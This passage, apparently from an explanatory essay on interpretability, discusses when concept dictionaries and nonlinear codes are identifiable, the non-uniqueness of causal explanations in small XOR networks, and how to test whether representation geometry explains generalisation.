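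The dictionary must also be identifiable, which requires sufficiently varied data. If every activation uses only one of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations lie on two lines, which reveal the atoms. But if activations combine both atoms with arbitrary positive and negative coefficients, they fill the plane, and any two non-parallel directions fit equally well. In larger dictionaries, atoms have to occur in enough different combinations to be separated. Two atoms that always occur together in fixed proportions could be replaced by a single atom that combines them.

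Nonlinear codes need stronger assumptions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independent hidden factors cannot generally be recovered from unlabelled data alone if the encoding can be any nonlinear function. For example, if brightness and pose are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the two axes by 45 degrees leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the original axes cannot be identified from the data.

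Additional information can resolve this. Suppose both factors have a variance of 1 indoors, but brightness has a variance of 4 outdoors. The rotated axes then have a covariance of 1.5 outdoors, while the original axes remain uncorrelated in both settings. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to prove that some nonlinear codes are identifiable if an observed variable, such as the setting, changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways. Augmentations can help in a similar way, within the limits described earlier.

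### Using attention weights and earlier layers

Fel and colleagues propose resolving the ambiguity by looking at how the network computes an activation. Attention weights and earlier layers contain information that is lost when the outputs are added together. In the hexagon example, if one attention head supplied the animal and another the position, recording their outputs separately would reveal two triangles.

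This would identify what each head contributes, which may differ from the model's concepts. Several heads could share one concept, and a single head's outputs could form a hexagon. Fel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that heads correspond to tiles.

Complete access to a network does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each input being true alone.

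An interchange intervention tests a candidate algorithm by running the network on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from another input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In a network that computes XOR, two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched several groups of neurons. Many smaller parts of the network could compute XOR by themselves, and each of these parts had several valid interpretations.

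These networks are much smaller than DINOv2, and an exhaustive search would be impossible in a large model. But the result shows that an explanation can pass a strict causal test without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations if they all support accurate predictions and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits and using more varied interventions to narrow the set.

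### From geometry to an explanation of generalisation

A geometric description explains generalisation if it predicts which new cases a model will get wrong, and if changing the geometry changes those errors. In the earlier example, where the circles lay one unit to the right of the squares, a shape probe trained without the blue square classified it as a circle. A good theory should predict such failures from the familiar combinations alone. Researchers could record the theory's predictions for models not used to develop it, and compare them with predictions from simpler measures, such as accuracy on familiar images.

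Researchers could then apply a reversible transformation, which changes the geometry but preserves the information. In the example, replacing (x, y) with (x − y, y) turns the slanted arrangement into a rectangle, and a newly trained shape probe now classifies the blue square correctly. Applying such a transformation to a real model's frozen embeddings would test whether the angles between concepts cause errors on new combinations. Random reversible transformations of similar strength would serve as a control.

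The explanation would also have to connect the geometry to training. For example, if randomly changing the colours of training images causes a model to lose information about colour, training the same network without those changes should make colour easier to read. If the geometric theory is right, the angles between the colour and shape directions in the retrained network should then predict which coloured objects it recognises in new combinations.
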